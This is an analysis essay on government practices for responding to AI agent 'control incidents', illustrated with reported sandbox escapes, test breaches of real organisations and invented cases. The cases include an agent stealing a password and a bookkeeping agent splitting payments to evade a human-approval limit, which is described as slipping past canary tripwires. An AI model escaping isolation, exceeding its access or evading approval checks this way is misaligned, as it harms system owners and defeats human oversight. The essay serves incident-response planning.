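Some incidents will also have mixed causes. Suppose a hidden command tells an agent to copy one file, the file is locked, and the agent steals an administrator's password to open it. The attacker asked for the file but perhaps not for the password theft. By writing "primary cause", the agencies seem to invite investigators to weigh the attacker's command against the agent's own actions, which would be hard to do before the final report, especially in the first hour.

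National Law Review expects the definition to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, and the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct. An insurance policy that covered "SI control incidents" might then pay nothing after a prompt injection, even if it caused the same damage as a control incident. Developers could avoid the operational problem by treating every unexplained event as a control incident until someone finds evidence of an attacker. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule has a similar default.

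NIST's longer-term plans also divide incidents by cause. Its Internal Report 8621 summarises the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, and sets out NIST's next steps. According to MeriTalk, these include updating its main incident response guide, which the October practices also build on. NIST is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

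Two parts would let NIST give specific advice on each kind of incident. But someone facing an unexplained payment should not have to choose between them before acting, so NIST could open both with the same first steps. Workshop participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react, which makes these shared steps more important.

They also pointed out that disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that has access to many services. Responders would need to know every permission the agent has and be able to revoke them all. This advice is useful whether the agent has been hacked, is confused or has escaped its controls. NIST has set no deadlines for this work, so the October practices may remain the main federal guidance for some time.

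### Similar break-ins with different remedies

Starting every response with the same steps can still be a problem if it leads developers to treat every incident as the same failure. Two of the summer's disclosures show why. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. From outside, this looked much like the incident OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier.

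The causes differed. Anthropic mainly blamed its test software and operational failures, according to TechRadar. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. At OpenAI, the agents were supposed to have no internet access but found their own way around the restriction. Lebanon24, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it.

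Anthropic could prevent many repeats by having someone check the network connection before each test and agreeing with its partner on who does it. A check would not have been enough at OpenAI, because its agents searched for flaws in whatever isolated them and would have kept doing so. OpenAI needed to change what training rewarded and watch the agents more closely, though those changes alone could still have left Anthropic's machines online.

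Whether Anthropic's cases fit the federal definition is also debatable. Its models were given a hacking task and told their surroundings were simulated, so the operator had arguably instructed them to attack any machine they could reach. But Anthropic surely had an implicit rule against attacking real companies, and the agencies' examples of unauthorised actions include exploiting "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error". A broader reading that includes these cases seems better, because otherwise a developer could escape the practices by making a mistake in its own instructions.

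These differences matter most in the recovery stage. On the first day, both companies had to stop their tests, save the evidence and notify the organisations whose systems their models had entered. They did not need to decide until later whether to fix a connection, a contract or a model. The practices would be more useful if the agencies added short annexes on recovery for different causes, like the annexes for chemicals and radiation in an all-hazards plan.

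### The organisations agents break into

A second criticism is that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents, although incidents also reach others. Writing in TechRadar, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and thinks the true number is probably more than 80. About half reached an outside party. He says none of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

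He is right about the intended readers, but less right about the content. The agencies ask developers to notify affected parties, share transcripts with them and set up channels for reports from outsiders. A victim could use such a channel if it suspected a particular developer, but Hugging Face didn't suspect OpenAI, and Services Australia didn't know it had been a victim until OpenAI wrote to it. The practices still depend heavily on the developer noticing what its agents have done.

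The Mitiga executive proposes ten changes for organisations that might become victims. They include keeping a list of every agent the organisation uses, giving each agent its own short-lived credentials, and storing logs where agents can't alter them. The advice on logs would help against any intruder. The list would not have helped Hugging Face or Services Australia, because OpenAI's agents came from outside. His company benefits if more organisations worry about agents in their systems.

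Most of a victim's work is ordinary intrusion response, which Hugging Face carried out without knowing who the intruder was. The agencies could help by adding a page that explains how to reach each large developer at night, which server addresses and times to send, and what records to ask for in return. They could publish it without waiting for NIST to finish its larger guides.

### When each clock starts

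Victims also need to hear about an incident quickly. Lebanon24 reports that in October the company OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for AI models had been exposed. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. An account holder can cancel such a key only through the company that issued it, and may not know that anyone else has it.

In September OpenAI set a target of disclosing incidents within six business days if they are ready to disclose, and within 12 if they need minor investigation. Ignoring public holidays, that is 8 to 10 calendar days or 16 to 18. Neither target covers incidents that need a major investigation, although those may be the ones affected organisations most need to hear about.

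The benefit depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If the clock had started with that internal record, the agency would have been notified by 20 August under the shorter target, 21 days sooner, or by 28 August under the longer one, 13 days sooner. But if an incident becomes "ready" only once staff have finished validating the facts, OpenAI could have met its target and still sent the email on 10 September.

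Singapore asks for immediate notice, which avoids arguments about readiness, though some notices will be wrong or incomplete. Australia plans to make reporting mandatory. In the United States, a Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

A report to a government does not by itself warn the victim, so Australia could also require developers to send the owner of the affected system a short first notice. That duty should apply whether or not an attacker instructed the agent.

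### A weekend of unauthorised payments

An invented case shows how far the practices apply when nobody has hacked anything. Suppose a developer, with the owner's consent, is testing a new agent as a bookkeeper for a small chain of dental clinics. The agent must keep suppliers' accounts up to date, and a person must approve any payment of $1,000 or more. Over a weekend, the agent splits a backlog of large invoices into 190 payments, each under $1,000, and sends out $184,000. On Sunday the owner notices that too little is left to pay Monday's wages.

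This should count as a control incident. The agencies name unauthorised financial transactions as an example, and the agent got around a rule meant to keep a person involved. But the severity depends on who is judging, because a loss that is trivial to a large AI company could close the clinics.

Some of the detection practices would have helped little. The agencies suggest placing canaries, a kind of tripwire, where an agent should never go. This agent stayed inside the accounts system and used its own valid login, so it would not have touched one. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning or a daily limit on total payments might have exposed the plan to divide the invoices.

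In the first response steps, staff shut the agent down, pause its copies at other test sites, cancel its access to the bank and save the logs. This prevents any more payments, but the practices have no step for dealing with the $184,000. Someone needs to ring the bank on Sunday, ask which transfers it can still stop, and arrange for the wages to be paid on time. The developer could lend the clinics the money, if anyone on duty has the authority to promise it.

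Following the standard recovery advice too literally could make matters worse. If staff restored the accounts software from Friday's clean copy, the clinics' records would lose the weekend's payments, but the bank's would still show them. On Monday a human bookkeeper would see the invoices listed as unpaid and might pay them again. Responders would first have to reconcile the accounts, which is routine for an accountant but might not occur to a cybersecurity team.

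It is also unclear whom the developer should notify. According to National Law Review's summary, affected parties are those whose systems an agent compromised or exploited. The clinics probably qualify, but their employees, who may not be paid on Monday, do not. The suppliers were paid money the clinics owed them, and some may have to return part of it because an invoice was in dispute. The bank could do the most to limit the loss, but its systems worked as intended, so it may not qualify.

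Now suppose that on Friday the agent had read an email from a supplier: "Please settle everything outstanding today." If the supplier was honest, neither the operator nor an adversary directed the payments, so they were uninstructed and this is a control incident. If a fraudster sent the same email with a new account number, an adversarial source directed the payments and the agencies' exclusion probably applies, even though the agent did the same thing.

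On Sunday, nobody may know whether the email was fraudulent or honest, but responders should make the same phone call in either case. The difference matters more on Monday. If the email was fraudulent, someone would need to contact the police. If it was honest, the developer would have to explain why its agent took orders from a supplier. In both cases, the developer would also need to find out why the agent evaded the approval limit, which the email had not mentioned.

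A short payments annex would fill most of these gaps. It could contain the bank's out-of-hours number, the name of someone who can approve an emergency loan, and an instruction to reconcile the accounts before restoring anything. It should also tell staff to ring the clinics' owner that day. A target of six business days, counted from Sunday, would let the developer wait until the Monday after the wages were due.
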